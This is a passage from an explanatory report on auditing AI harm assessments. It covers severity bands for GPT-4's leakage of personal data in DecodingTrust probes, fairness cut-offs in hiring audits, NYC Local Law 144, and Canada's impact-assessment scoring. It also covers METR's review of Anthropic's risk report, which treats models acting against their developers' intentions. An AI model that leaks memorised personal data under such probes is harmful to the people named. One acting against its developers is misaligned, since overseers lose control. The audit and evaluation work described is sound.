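Grading by the worst result has its own problems. Extra probes can raise the peak but never lower it, so a model whose auditor tries harder attacks tends to get a worse grade. Two grades are comparable only if both models were tested with the same probes. The peak also hides good results. A model that leaked 84% of the time under all three conditions would get the same E and "systemic" flag as GPT-4, even though GPT-4 passed the simplest test. The flag helps, but a reader needs all three rates to see this difference.

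The peak is least useful when there are many results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from an experiment in which language models ranked the CVs of equally qualified applicants for real job descriptions. For one model, it compares how often white men and Black men reached the top 50 in each screening. The impact ratio averaged 0.763 but ranged from 0.042 to 1. Grading by the peak would base the model's rating entirely on the screening with the ratio of 0.042, however unusual it was. The paper instead reports the share of screenings with a ratio below 0.80, which was 55.41%. That share seems a better summary for large experiments, while the peak suits a handful of probes that an auditor has chosen to represent increasingly determined attackers.

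### Stricter bands for memorised data

A language model can also leak personal information that it memorised from its training data. Eticas grades this memorisation more strictly than disclosure, giving it a severity of 5 once the rate reaches 30%, rather than 60%.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify this by what the user knows. In disclosure, the user entered the information and has some awareness of having exposed it, whereas memorised information comes from the training data and the user has no such awareness. They conclude that a much lower rate of memorisation is already a structural failure of privacy.

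The choice of bands affects the rating in a second DecodingTrust experiment, which gave GPT-4 the names of people from a collection of e-mails at the energy company Enron and asked for their addresses. GPT-4 got up to 48.19% right when it was first shown five other people's addresses at the same domain (the part after the @). That rate would be a 5 on the memorisation bands but at most a 4 on the disclosure bands.

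That experiment also shows how much a rating can depend on the probe. When the examples came from other domains, GPT-4 never got more than 0.43% right. Some of the correct answers at known domains may have been guesses rather than memorised addresses, since the examples could help the model work out the rest of an address. An auditor who reports only "memorisation: 5" leaves out that the attacker needed to know the domain.

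The argument from awareness is convincing when users type in their own details, but weaker when the details belong to someone else. If a call-centre worker enters a customer's address and the chatbot later reveals it, the customer may have been as unaware as the people in the Enron e-mails. An auditor of such a chatbot would have good reason to apply the stricter bands to disclosure as well.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues allow some exceptions. In regulated settings, they say, a single leak of identifying information may deserve a higher severity whatever the rate. This is sensible, but it means the bands don't fully determine the rating. Two auditors with the same test results could disagree about whether the exception applies, so the auditor should record when they use it and why.

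### Who can check the cut-offs?

The privacy example shows that an auditor can follow Eticas's steps from a risk to a grade, but it shows little else. Eticas took the results from a published benchmark instead of testing a client's system. The model, GPT-4-0314, dates from March 2023, so its E grade isn't evidence about current models.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the bands as a first calibration that they expect to refine. They explain why memorisation should have a lower cut-off than disclosure, but not why they set the cut-offs at 30% and 60%. They also don't report any test of whether the ratings match the harm people suffer.

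Their text states where the top band starts for each mechanism, so a reader can confirm that 84% is a 5 but can't work out whether a 20% disclosure rate would be a 2 or a 3. For most other risks, Eticas publishes no bands at all. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give two main reasons:

- One complete example is enough for others to reproduce the structure of the method, and more examples would expose the firm's working methods without strengthening the argument.
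- The unpublished calibrations contain the firm's accumulated experience. Eticas sells audits, as the paper's statement of competing interests acknowledges, and treats this layer as proprietary.

The first reason is partly fair, because another firm could use the example to design its own bands. But the example doesn't help somebody who wants to check a rating. If Eticas gave the shop chain's tool a 4 for discrimination, a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether the ratio was in the right band, or whether a competitor's tool with the same ratio had also received a 4. Eticas records the threshold it used for each result, so as a compromise it could show the relevant thresholds to the client and the regulator without publishing the whole collection.

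MLCommons publishes every grade threshold for its *AILuminate* test but keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers can't train their models to pass it. A system is "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its answers are unacceptable. The other grades depend on how its share of unacceptable answers compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons derives from the two best-scoring small, relatively open models. A system with between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share is "Good", and one with at least three times the reference share is "Poor". Anyone who has both shares can recompute the grade.

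It is easier to justify keeping prompts secret than cut-offs, because a developer who has seen the prompts can train a model to answer those and little else. If the developer knows that the cut-off for a severity rating of 5 is 60%, they still have to make the model leak less to avoid that rating, though they might stop at 59%.

Public thresholds don't turn a test result into a measure of harm, either. MLCommons states that it didn't develop its hazard categories for assessing the risk of actual harm. Its relative thresholds also depend on a reference system, so an unchanged model could drop from "Good" to "Fair" if that system improved.

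### Results near a cut-off

A result from a limited number of tests has a margin of error, which can extend across a cut-off. With 100 attempts, GPT-4's disclosure rate of 51% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate could be as high as 61%, which would be rated 5. The overall grade of E would not change, because the 84% result would stay above 60% even with its own margin. But if the auditor had stopped after one example, the rating would have been uncertain.

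More tests reduce the margin slowly, and the auditor would need about 2,400 attempts to bring it down to two points. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes the same difficulty in bias tests, where an audit may use up its budget without reaching an answer if the true disparity is close to the limit. In such cases, reporting "4 or 5" is more honest than choosing one.

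Readers often can't tell whether a result is near a cut-off in this sense. Wilson and colleagues looked at 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in hiring tools, and 21 didn't indicate how much the results might vary.

The position of the cut-off can matter more than the margin of error. In Wilson and colleagues' CV data, 55.41% of screenings counted as discriminatory with a cut-off of 0.80, but only 20.72% with a cut-off of 0.666, even though the model's behaviour was identical. The lower cut-off is also defensible because, if 50 people reach the shortlist, a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest gap that is statistically significant, and 20 ÷ 30 is about 0.666. Wilson and colleagues point out that 0.80 comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows it marks unfairness better than 0.70 or 0.90. They suggest reporting the chance of harm as a range, from about 20% to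 57%.

A threshold that works in one place can fail in another. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated audits of decisions about people in different cities. Even a fair system shows some disparity by chance, and the amount depends on where people live. When the auditors borrowed a threshold from another population, they wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems. When they calibrated the threshold to the population being audited, they wrongly flagged between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. However, they also caught fewer unfair systems, 22.4% instead of 27.4%.

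Jafta and colleagues conclude that regulators should standardise the procedure for setting a threshold, not the number itself. This is compatible with shared severity bands, because the threshold is used to decide whether a disparity is more than chance, and the bands are used to rate how serious it is. An auditor could use a local threshold to establish that there is a disparity and then rate it with shared bands. In both steps, the auditor should settle the value judgments before seeing the outcomes, because Jafta and colleagues warn that someone who chooses afterwards could produce any verdict they liked.

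### One impact ratio, two uses

Brown and colleagues note that technically identical algorithms can get very different audit results depending on how people develop and use them. Jafta and colleagues give the example of location. It is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, because some places flood more, but it isn't legitimate to lower someone's credit score just for living in a poor neighbourhood.

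The same is true of the shop chain's ratio. At present, nobody reads a CV that scores below 60. Suppose a second chain buys the same tool and gets the same ratio of 0.60, but its recruiters read every CV and use the score only to decide the order. Applicants who score below 60 wait three days longer for a reply. An auditor might set these bands for the two uses:

| Impact ratio | Severity if low scorers are out of the running | Severity if low scorers wait three more days |
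|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or above | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 to just under 0.80 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.50 to just under 0.65 | 4 | 2 |
| Below 0.50 | 5 | 2 |

The ratio of 0.60 gets a 4 at the first chain and a 2 at the second. No ratio gets more than a 2 at the second chain, because nobody loses more than three days even with the widest gap. These numbers are illustrative, but an auditor who wrote them down before testing would have to explain them, and applicants could object.

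The auditor would also have to check that the second chain works as it claims. If its recruiters fill the interview slots as they read, there will be none left for some of the women at the back of the queue. For them, waiting is the same as rejection, and the stricter bands should apply.

How the system is used also affects how much testing is worthwhile. With 100 women and 100 men, a measured ratio of 0.60 has a margin of error from about 0.42 to 0.86. At the first chain, that range covers every severity in the table from 1 to 5, so the auditor needs many more CVs before the rating means much. At the second chain, the rating is 1 or 2 anywhere in that range, so the auditor's time would be better spent watching how the recruiters fill the slots.

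## What can an outside auditor check in a harm assessment?

An outside auditor can check most of the work behind a harm rating, but often can't show that the rating is right. If the shop chain rates a missed interview as medium severity, the auditor can find out who chose the rating, when, and from what evidence, and can repeat the arithmetic. But nobody can yet check a prediction that 8 in 100 women will miss interviews next winter.

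Lam and colleagues designed the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor judges whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The audit criteria restate those requirements as conditions that an auditor can judge met or unmet from evidence. The system complies only if it meets all of them. The criteria are public, so readers of the audit report can see what the auditor was looking for.

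The audit has five steps, which the chain could go through like this:

1. The auditor scopes the system through a questionnaire or interviews. They learn how the tool scores CVs, which ones recruiters see, and that the chain has run a bias test.
2. The chain submits documents, such as the test results and the harm assessment. The auditor compares them with the criteria, asks for whatever is missing, and forms a preliminary opinion.
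3. The auditor verifies that the documents are true. They might look through e-mails, for example, to confirm that the 12 interviews with rejected applicants took place.
4. The auditor publishes a report with a finding for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The chain may first review it for factual errors and important omissions.
5. The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

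Lam and colleagues separate the second and third steps because a document can satisfy a criterion and still be false. The chain chooses what to submit, which is a weakness of the procedure. The auditor can partly get around this by asking for complete records, such as every complaint from the past year, and choosing which ones to examine.

### The criteria for New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The only analysis it explicitly requires is a comparison of outcomes by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for this comparison and added others for governance and risk assessment. They argue that an auditor can't judge how rigorous the numbers are without knowing who is responsible for bias and which harms the company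 has considered.

The eight disparate impact criteria cover the data, definitions and calculations. The chain would have to justify its pass mark of 60 and report the margin of error. Because its ratio is below 0.80, the chain would also have to justify the disadvantage to women. The three governance criteria require the company to make a party accountable for these risks, define that party's duties, and show that the party carried them out before the audit began. The party must also have influence over product changes.

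The risk assessment criteria are the closest to a check of a harm assessment:

| Criterion | Evidence that the auditor needs | What the chain could submit |
|---|---|---|
| R.A: The company has completed a risk assessment of the tool | A completion date less than one year before the audit report comes out | The assessment, with its version history |
| R.B: The assessment identifies relevant risks related to bias | Risks from various biases at all stages of the tool's life, and awareness of the people whom decisions at each stage could affect | Entries on the old hiring decisions used in training, the pass mark and the recruiters' habits, each naming groups of applicants |
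| R.C: The assessment evaluates those risks appropriately | The perspectives of several affected groups inside and outside the company, with reasons for how and how much each risk affects them; a sufficiently rigorous scheme with more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity; a justification for the evaluation | The scales, the ratings and the reasons for each rating |

An auditor can settle R.A by looking at a date, but R.C is much harder to settle. Lam and colleagues want criteria that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion, yet two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether an assessment is "sufficiently rigorous". The rating scheme can use numbers or words, and no criterion covers how the company combines its ratings. A company could therefore multiply ordinal ratings, despite the problems that causes, and still pass.

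The criteria also don't set a maximum acceptable rating or require the company to reduce any harm. The chain could pass all three if it rated missed interviews as highly likely, gave good reasons and did nothing to prevent them. An assessor could also satisfy the requirement for outside perspectives by imagining what applicants would say, without talking to any of them.

### How the risk assessment can change the bias test

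Lam and colleagues expect the auditors of the three groups of criteria to talk to each other. In their example, a hiring tool shows candidates to recruiters in pages, and the company's risk assessment records that people on the first page are much more likely to get an interview or a call. The auditor who reads the assessment should tell the auditor of the bias test, who then has to consider whether the test accounts for page order and whether its measure of success still makes sense.

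Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, but the first page lists 5 women and 15 men.

impact ratio for passing = 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00

impact ratio for reaching the first page = 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.33

Both calculations are correct, but if recruiters seldom open the second page, the first ratio measures something that hardly affects anyone's chances. An auditor who had only recalculated it would have approved the test. This is probably the best argument for including a harm assessment in a bias audit even where the law doesn't require one.

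### A published audit

HackerRank, which provides coding tests for hiring, has published an audit that closely follows these criteria. The audit covers software that flags candidates who seem to have had outside help with a test. The software passed on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, according to *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (Brown, 2024). Shea Brown, the lead auditor, co-wrote the criterion audit framework and works at BABL AI, which sells such audits.

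The verification was indirect. HackerRank ran the tests, and the auditors inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed employees, and watched staff carry out some of the analysis. Their opinion gives "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing for a high level of confidence that falls short of a guarantee. The opinion doesn't certify that the system is free of bias. HackerRank had no self-reported data on race or sex, so it used software that guesses both from names.

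The report lists a spreadsheet, notes, and testimony from participants as evidence for the risk assessment, but reproduces none of it. Readers therefore can't see which harms were considered, how they were rated, or when the assessment was completed. They can't tell whether HackerRank considered the harm to an honest candidate who loses a job because of a false flag, or how severe it thought that harm would be. The impact ratios don't help, because they count everyone who was flagged, including people who cheated.

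Readers can check the published numbers, and some of them don't add up:

- The selection rates for Black and Hispanic applicants are 0.762 and 0.860, which gives an impact ratio of 0.886. The published ratio is 0.866.
- One table lists 1,070 Black applicants. Another lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, or 1,614 in total.
- The overall selection rate is 0.774 for white applicants and 0.835 for Asian applicants. In the table that splits them by sex, both white rates are above 0.83 and both Asian rates are below 0.78. Someone has probably swapped the two labels in one of the tables.

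These may be slips from copying the report onto a web page, and correcting them wouldn't bring any ratio below 0.80, but an audit should catch such mistakes. HackerRank last tested the system on May 10, 2023, more than 14 months before the opinion of July 22, 2024. The criteria normally require a test less than a year before the audit starts, but the report doesn't give the start date, so a reader can't tell from it whether the test was recent enough.

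### What an auditor can check with access to the files

An auditor inside the chain could go much further than a reader of a public summary. Each part of the harm assessment needs a different kind of check:

| Output | Check | Example from the chain | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Coverage: compare it with a taxonomy, incident records and a list that the auditor wrote first | Nobody has spoken to applicants with disabilities | Whether both lists miss the same harm |
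| Ratings | Independent re-rating: a second assessor rates a sample from the same evidence, without seeing the first ratings | The second assessor also gives a missed interview a 5 for severity | Which rating is right, if they differ |
| Totals | Recalculation | 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 | Whether the formula ranks harms sensibly |
| Evidence | Tracing to the source, and repeat tests | Find the interview notes behind "months of pay", and run the 200 CVs again | Whether future applicants will resemble past ones |
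| Safeguards | Proof of operation | Records show who reread each rejected CV, and when | Whether recruiters will keep doing it |
| Sign-off | Authority and date | The manager who accepted the residual risk had the power to stop the launch, and signed before it | Whether the manager thought hard about it |

Re-rating gives weaker evidence than recalculation, since careful people can rate the same harm differently without either having made a mistake. It is still useful for finding ratings that nobody can explain. If the second assessor gives a harm an 8 and the chain gave it a 3, the auditor can check whether the chain used information that the second assessor didn't have.

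An auditor who traces evidence to its source can find mistakes that aren't visible in the conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that the AI developer Anthropic published in February. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how they used a model, and METR found that Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It concluded that the report didn't contain enough evidence for its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

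METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. An auditor should assess the rating and the evidence for it separately, since a rating can be right even if the evidence is poor. If the auditor reports only that the rating seems right, the company has little reason to provide better evidence next time.

The auditor needs evidence that people carry out the safeguards. A written policy that recruiters reread CVs with career breaks doesn't show that they do so. Time-stamped records are better evidence, particularly if they show that recruiters reread the CVs before the interview slots were full. The auditor could also submit a few strong test CVs with career breaks and see whether a recruiter rereads them and puts them forward for interview.

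### Claims that only the future can test

The residual likelihood of "about 8 in 100" combines two claims. The first is that rereading restored 12 of the 20 women in the trial, which an auditor can verify now from the records. The second is a forecast that 8 in 100 women will miss interviews in later hiring rounds.

An auditor can still check whether the chain's forecast is specific enough for later events to contradict it. The forecast should state the group, the period, the expected number and how to count the cases. Suppose the chain predicts 8 missed interviews per 100 women who apply next year, and 500 apply. That implies 40, and if the forecast is right, the count would usually fall between 28 and 52. A count of 45 would fit the forecast reasonably well, but a count of 60 would mean it was probably too low.

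Somebody has to look for these cases, because a woman who never learns why the tool rejected her won't complain. The chain could have an independent recruiter reread a random sample of rejected CVs each quarter. Without a check like that, a year with no complaints would be very weak evidence that the safeguard works.

Forecasts of rare harms are much harder to check. The chain estimates that 2 applicants in 10,000 will spend years out of work. If 5,000 people apply, the expected number of cases is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none even if the estimate is exactly right. The chain would need about 15,000 applicants with no cases before it could be 95% confident that the rate is below 2 in 10,000. Most employers will never have that many applicants, so for the rarest and most serious harms an auditor mainly has to judge the reasoning behind the estimate.

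### Audit risk is not risk to people

Auditors also use the word "risk" for the chance that their own conclusion is wrong. This matters for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. As Lam and colleagues note, the detailed rules identify three audit risks, and auditors have to analyse these risks before choosing their methods:

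- Inherent risk is the risk that a platform breaks its obligations because of the nature of its service, how people use it, or the obligation itself.
- Control risk is the risk that the platform's internal checks don't prevent the breach or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it.

The Act doesn't apply to the shop chain, but the same reasoning works for its safeguard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that recruiters skip some of the rereading in the December rush, and a 40% chance that their manager doesn't notice. Suppose also that if they do skip some, it will be 6 of the 60 CVs they should have reread. An auditor who checks 10 of the 60 at random has a 32% chance of missing all six. Financial auditors sometimes multiply the three risks:

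audit risk = 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.064

There is therefore about a 6% chance that recruiters skip CVs and neither the manager nor the auditor finds out. If the auditor checks 20 CVs, the detection risk falls to 8% and the audit risk to under 2%. Only the detection risk is calculated, while the chances that recruiters skip CVs and that the manager misses it are guesses. The example still shows why auditors should test more where they expect trouble and don't trust the company's internal checks.

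These figures do not measure how badly anyone could be hurt. When the auditor checks 20 CVs instead of 10, the audit risk falls, but the women whose CVs were not checked are no better off. An audit of a platform's records could be reliable because the platform clearly documents the harm its feed does to teenagers, even though that harm continues. A harmless website could be difficult to audit if its records are disorganised. If an audit report calls a risk "low", readers should check whether it means the audit risk or the risk of harm.

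The outcome of an audit under the Act can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", depending on how far the platform complies with its obligations. A positive outcome on risk assessment means that the platform assessed its risks as the law requires, but those risks may still be large.

### How Local Law 144 has worked

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and few employers have published audits since. In *Null Compliance*, by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies had one.

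An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no hiring tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, some employers claim that their tools fall outside the definition, and many don't record applicants' race and gender. The published audits therefore probably aren't a representative sample of hiring tools.

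The law may have had effects that the published audits don't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers who avoided automated tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on what employers used instead. If recruiters screened the CVs themselves, they could be just as biased, and the law wouldn't require anyone to check.

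In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

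RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases among the same companies. The gap suggests that the department's detection risk was very high, although the 17 cases were only potential violations and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. The announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had particular trouble where employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. Applicants are also least likely to notice a problem in those cases. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them.

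Better enforcement would lead to more published audits, but not necessarily to less harm. As Lam and colleagues point out, the law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. An employer can comply by having the tool audited within the year before using it and posting the summary. If the shop chain were in New York, it could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. The law doesn't require a harm assessment either, so an employer can choose an auditor who doesn't ask for one, and auditors who want more clients have a reason not to ask.

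### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers also assess the harm their own models could cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic threats such as models acting against their developers' intentions. Another section covers models that automate research and development. METR reviewed both topics but had very different access for each.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In criterion-audit terms, they could review the documentation but not verify it, because they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but had no underlying data to check its figures against.

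METR was able to check much more in the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes data on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models, so its verification was thorough but indirect.

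The main dispute was about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

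The private version was less certain. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR recalculated one of the leading indicators in the private report, got 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

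The result was near a cut-off, but readers of the public version couldn't tell how near, because the wording matched Anthropic's central estimate and left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models available on July 15 were low. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then. METR had also accepted the overall rating in the February report while disputing part of the case for it.

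METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Most of the team concluded that by October, the pace was about twice that of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, scores on a combined benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but called this estimate subjective. These figures describe October, so they can't show that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. The figure of 1.97 is more relevant to that statement because it comes from the report METR was reviewing.

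The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

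Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the arrangement is clearly better than a review by people who saw only the public report. METR could compare the public wording with the private estimate, and readers at least know where evidence is missing. But readers have to trust METR, much as readers of the HackerRank audit have to trust BABL AI about a spreadsheet they can't see. A second evaluator with the same access could help, since two teams that reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one.

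Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the redacted material, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy also counts progress that the company expects, whether it has crossed the threshold depends partly on a forecast. An evaluator with access can examine the reasons for that forecast now, but can't test it until the models exist.

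## How can an audit use an impact assessment that already exists?

An auditor can usually reuse the facts in an existing impact assessment, such as what the system does and whose data it uses. The final impact level is less reusable, because it depends on the scoring scheme's rules as well as on the system. Canada's government adds up points for a whole project and converts the total into a level. A method from the European Commission's research directorate gives each human right its own level and never combines them, so the same system could look harmless under one scheme and worrying under the other.

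### How Canada adds up the points

Canadian federal departments have to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any software that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each question has a weight that depends on how much risk it adds or removes. The answers about risk add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169:

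| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, dignity, health, money and the environment, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
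| Data | Personal information, security, sources, bias | 16 | 55 |

The answers about mitigation add up to a separate score of at most 77. Consulting people can earn 10 of those points, and measures such as audit trails, appeals and privacy safeguards can earn the other 67. The mitigation score lowers the raw score by 15%, but only if it reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points.

The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level and some of the department's duties. The details on peer review come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

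| Impact level | Percentage | Peer review before launch | Continuity and contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | No |
| 2: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | No |
| 3: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Yes |
| 4: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, writing at least two independent reports | Yes |

At higher levels, people also have to be more involved in the decisions. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers before development starts, test and monitor the system's results, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

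The 80% rule makes some answers far more important than others. Suppose a project has a raw score of 95 and a mitigation score of 61:

95 ÷ 169 = 56%, or level 3

With one more mitigation point, the project drops a level:

95 × 0.85 ÷ 169 = 48%, or level 2

The point that lifts a mitigation score above the cut-off could come from any mitigation question, including one unrelated to the project's main risk. An auditor who sees a score just above the cut-off should check the mitigation answers first.

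A bigger problem with using the score to judge harm is that it mixes effects on people with facts about the software. A system with all 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which is level 2, or "moderate". A system with all 55 points for data and none for impact would also be level 2. No real project would look like either of these, but they show that severe effects on people can't produce a high level by themselves. Other ratings made by adding points have the same weakness.

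The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but on questions about risk it lets a department lower its score by not finding out the answer. An auditor should therefore ask which answers the department chose because it didn't know.

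The scheme still works reasonably well for its main purpose, deciding how much scrutiny a project needs. Departments complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before launch, and they must publish the final version. The published answers let an outsider follow the scoring question by question, and few private companies publish anything comparable.

### The employment insurance assessment

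Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for employment insurance. When new information about a claim arrives, staff have to recalculate the benefit. This has created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether the benefit on each terminated or dormant claim should go up, go down or stay the same. The department can then close the "no change" cases and give officers more time for the others.

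The system has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it at level 1. The published points add up to these totals. Of the 30 risk points, 18 are for data, 9 for impact, 2 for the project and 1 for the type of decision. The mitigation score is too low to earn the deduction, so the final score is also 30. The department used version 0.10.0 of the form and didn't publish the maximum for that version. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18%, well within level 1.

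The score reflects the system's use of data more than its effects on claimants. The department got four points for using several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems. Its answers on rights, dignity, health and economic interests earned one point each, or four in total.

An auditor could check many of the answers:

| The department's answer | Points | How an auditor could check it |
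|---|---|---|
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 for risk | Look at the system's design and its live connections |
| The information stays in a closed system with no connections to any other | 1 for mitigation | Use the same records, since both answers can't be right as they stand |
| The system supports an officer's decision | 2 for risk | Take a sample of closed cases and see whether an officer opened each one |
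| The algorithm isn't difficult to explain | 0 for risk | Ask staff why the model put particular claims in the "no change" group |
| Claimants can challenge the decision | 2 for mitigation | Find out how a claimant would learn that there was a decision to challenge |
| The effect on people's economic interests is little to none | 1 for risk | Have officers recalculate a random sample of the closed cases |

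The contradiction between the first two answers is easy to find, but resolving it either way leaves the system at level 1. If the system really is closed, the raw score falls to 26. If it isn't, the mitigation score falls to 28.

The answer about explanation deserves more attention because the department also answered that the system can't produce reasons for its decisions when required. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Staff may be able to explain in general how it works, but that may not help much when a claimant asks why the system left their benefit unchanged.

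The officer's role is also unclear. The department classed the system as partial automation, in which an officer gets help with a decision. But it also planned to close cases in the "no change" group and have officers check a random sample of them. If no officer opens the other cases, the decisions on them are in effect fully automated.

The answer on economic interests matters most to claimants. The department justified it by writing that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%, and that the worst case is a claim "eligible for a higher benefit rate" that the model marks as unchanged. In that case, someone who has lost their job doesn't get money they are owed. The department gives no figures for how often this happens or how much money is involved, though it may be right that it is rare or that the amounts are small.

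The 90% could also mean either of two things. It could be the share of cases needing no change that the model marks correctly. If 8,000 of 10,000 recalculations need no change, the model would correctly mark 7,200 of them, but we still wouldn't know how many of the other 2,000 it also marks "no change". Or it could be the share of the model's "no change" results that are correct, in which case one in ten of the closed cases is wrong. Some of the people affected were overpaid and benefit from the mistake, and others were underpaid. An auditor would need the full table of predictions against correct results, with underpayments listed separately.

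The department described the effects as reversible and probably brief. An underpayment is reversible if somebody notices it. As one safeguard, officers go ahead with the recalculation if a claimant asks about their file, but level 1 doesn't require the department to tell claimants that it uses the system, and a claimant who doesn't know about the underpayment has no reason to ask.

The written reasons are generally weak. The department used the same paragraph to explain why the effects would be brief and reversible, and why they would barely affect people's rights or their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. That paragraph describes how the model would reduce the backlog and free up officers' time. The department used a second paragraph, about officers' workload, to explain why the effects on health and the natural environment would be small. These paragraphs give an auditor no reason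 to believe the answers, though the answers could still be correct.

The department consulted legal, privacy and policy staff but nobody outside the federal government. It also hadn't analyzed the data using Gender Based Analysis Plus, a Canadian procedure for finding out how a policy affects different groups. An auditor therefore couldn't use the assessment as evidence that the model works equally well for, say, seasonal workers and people returning from parental leave.

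### Peer review starts at level 2

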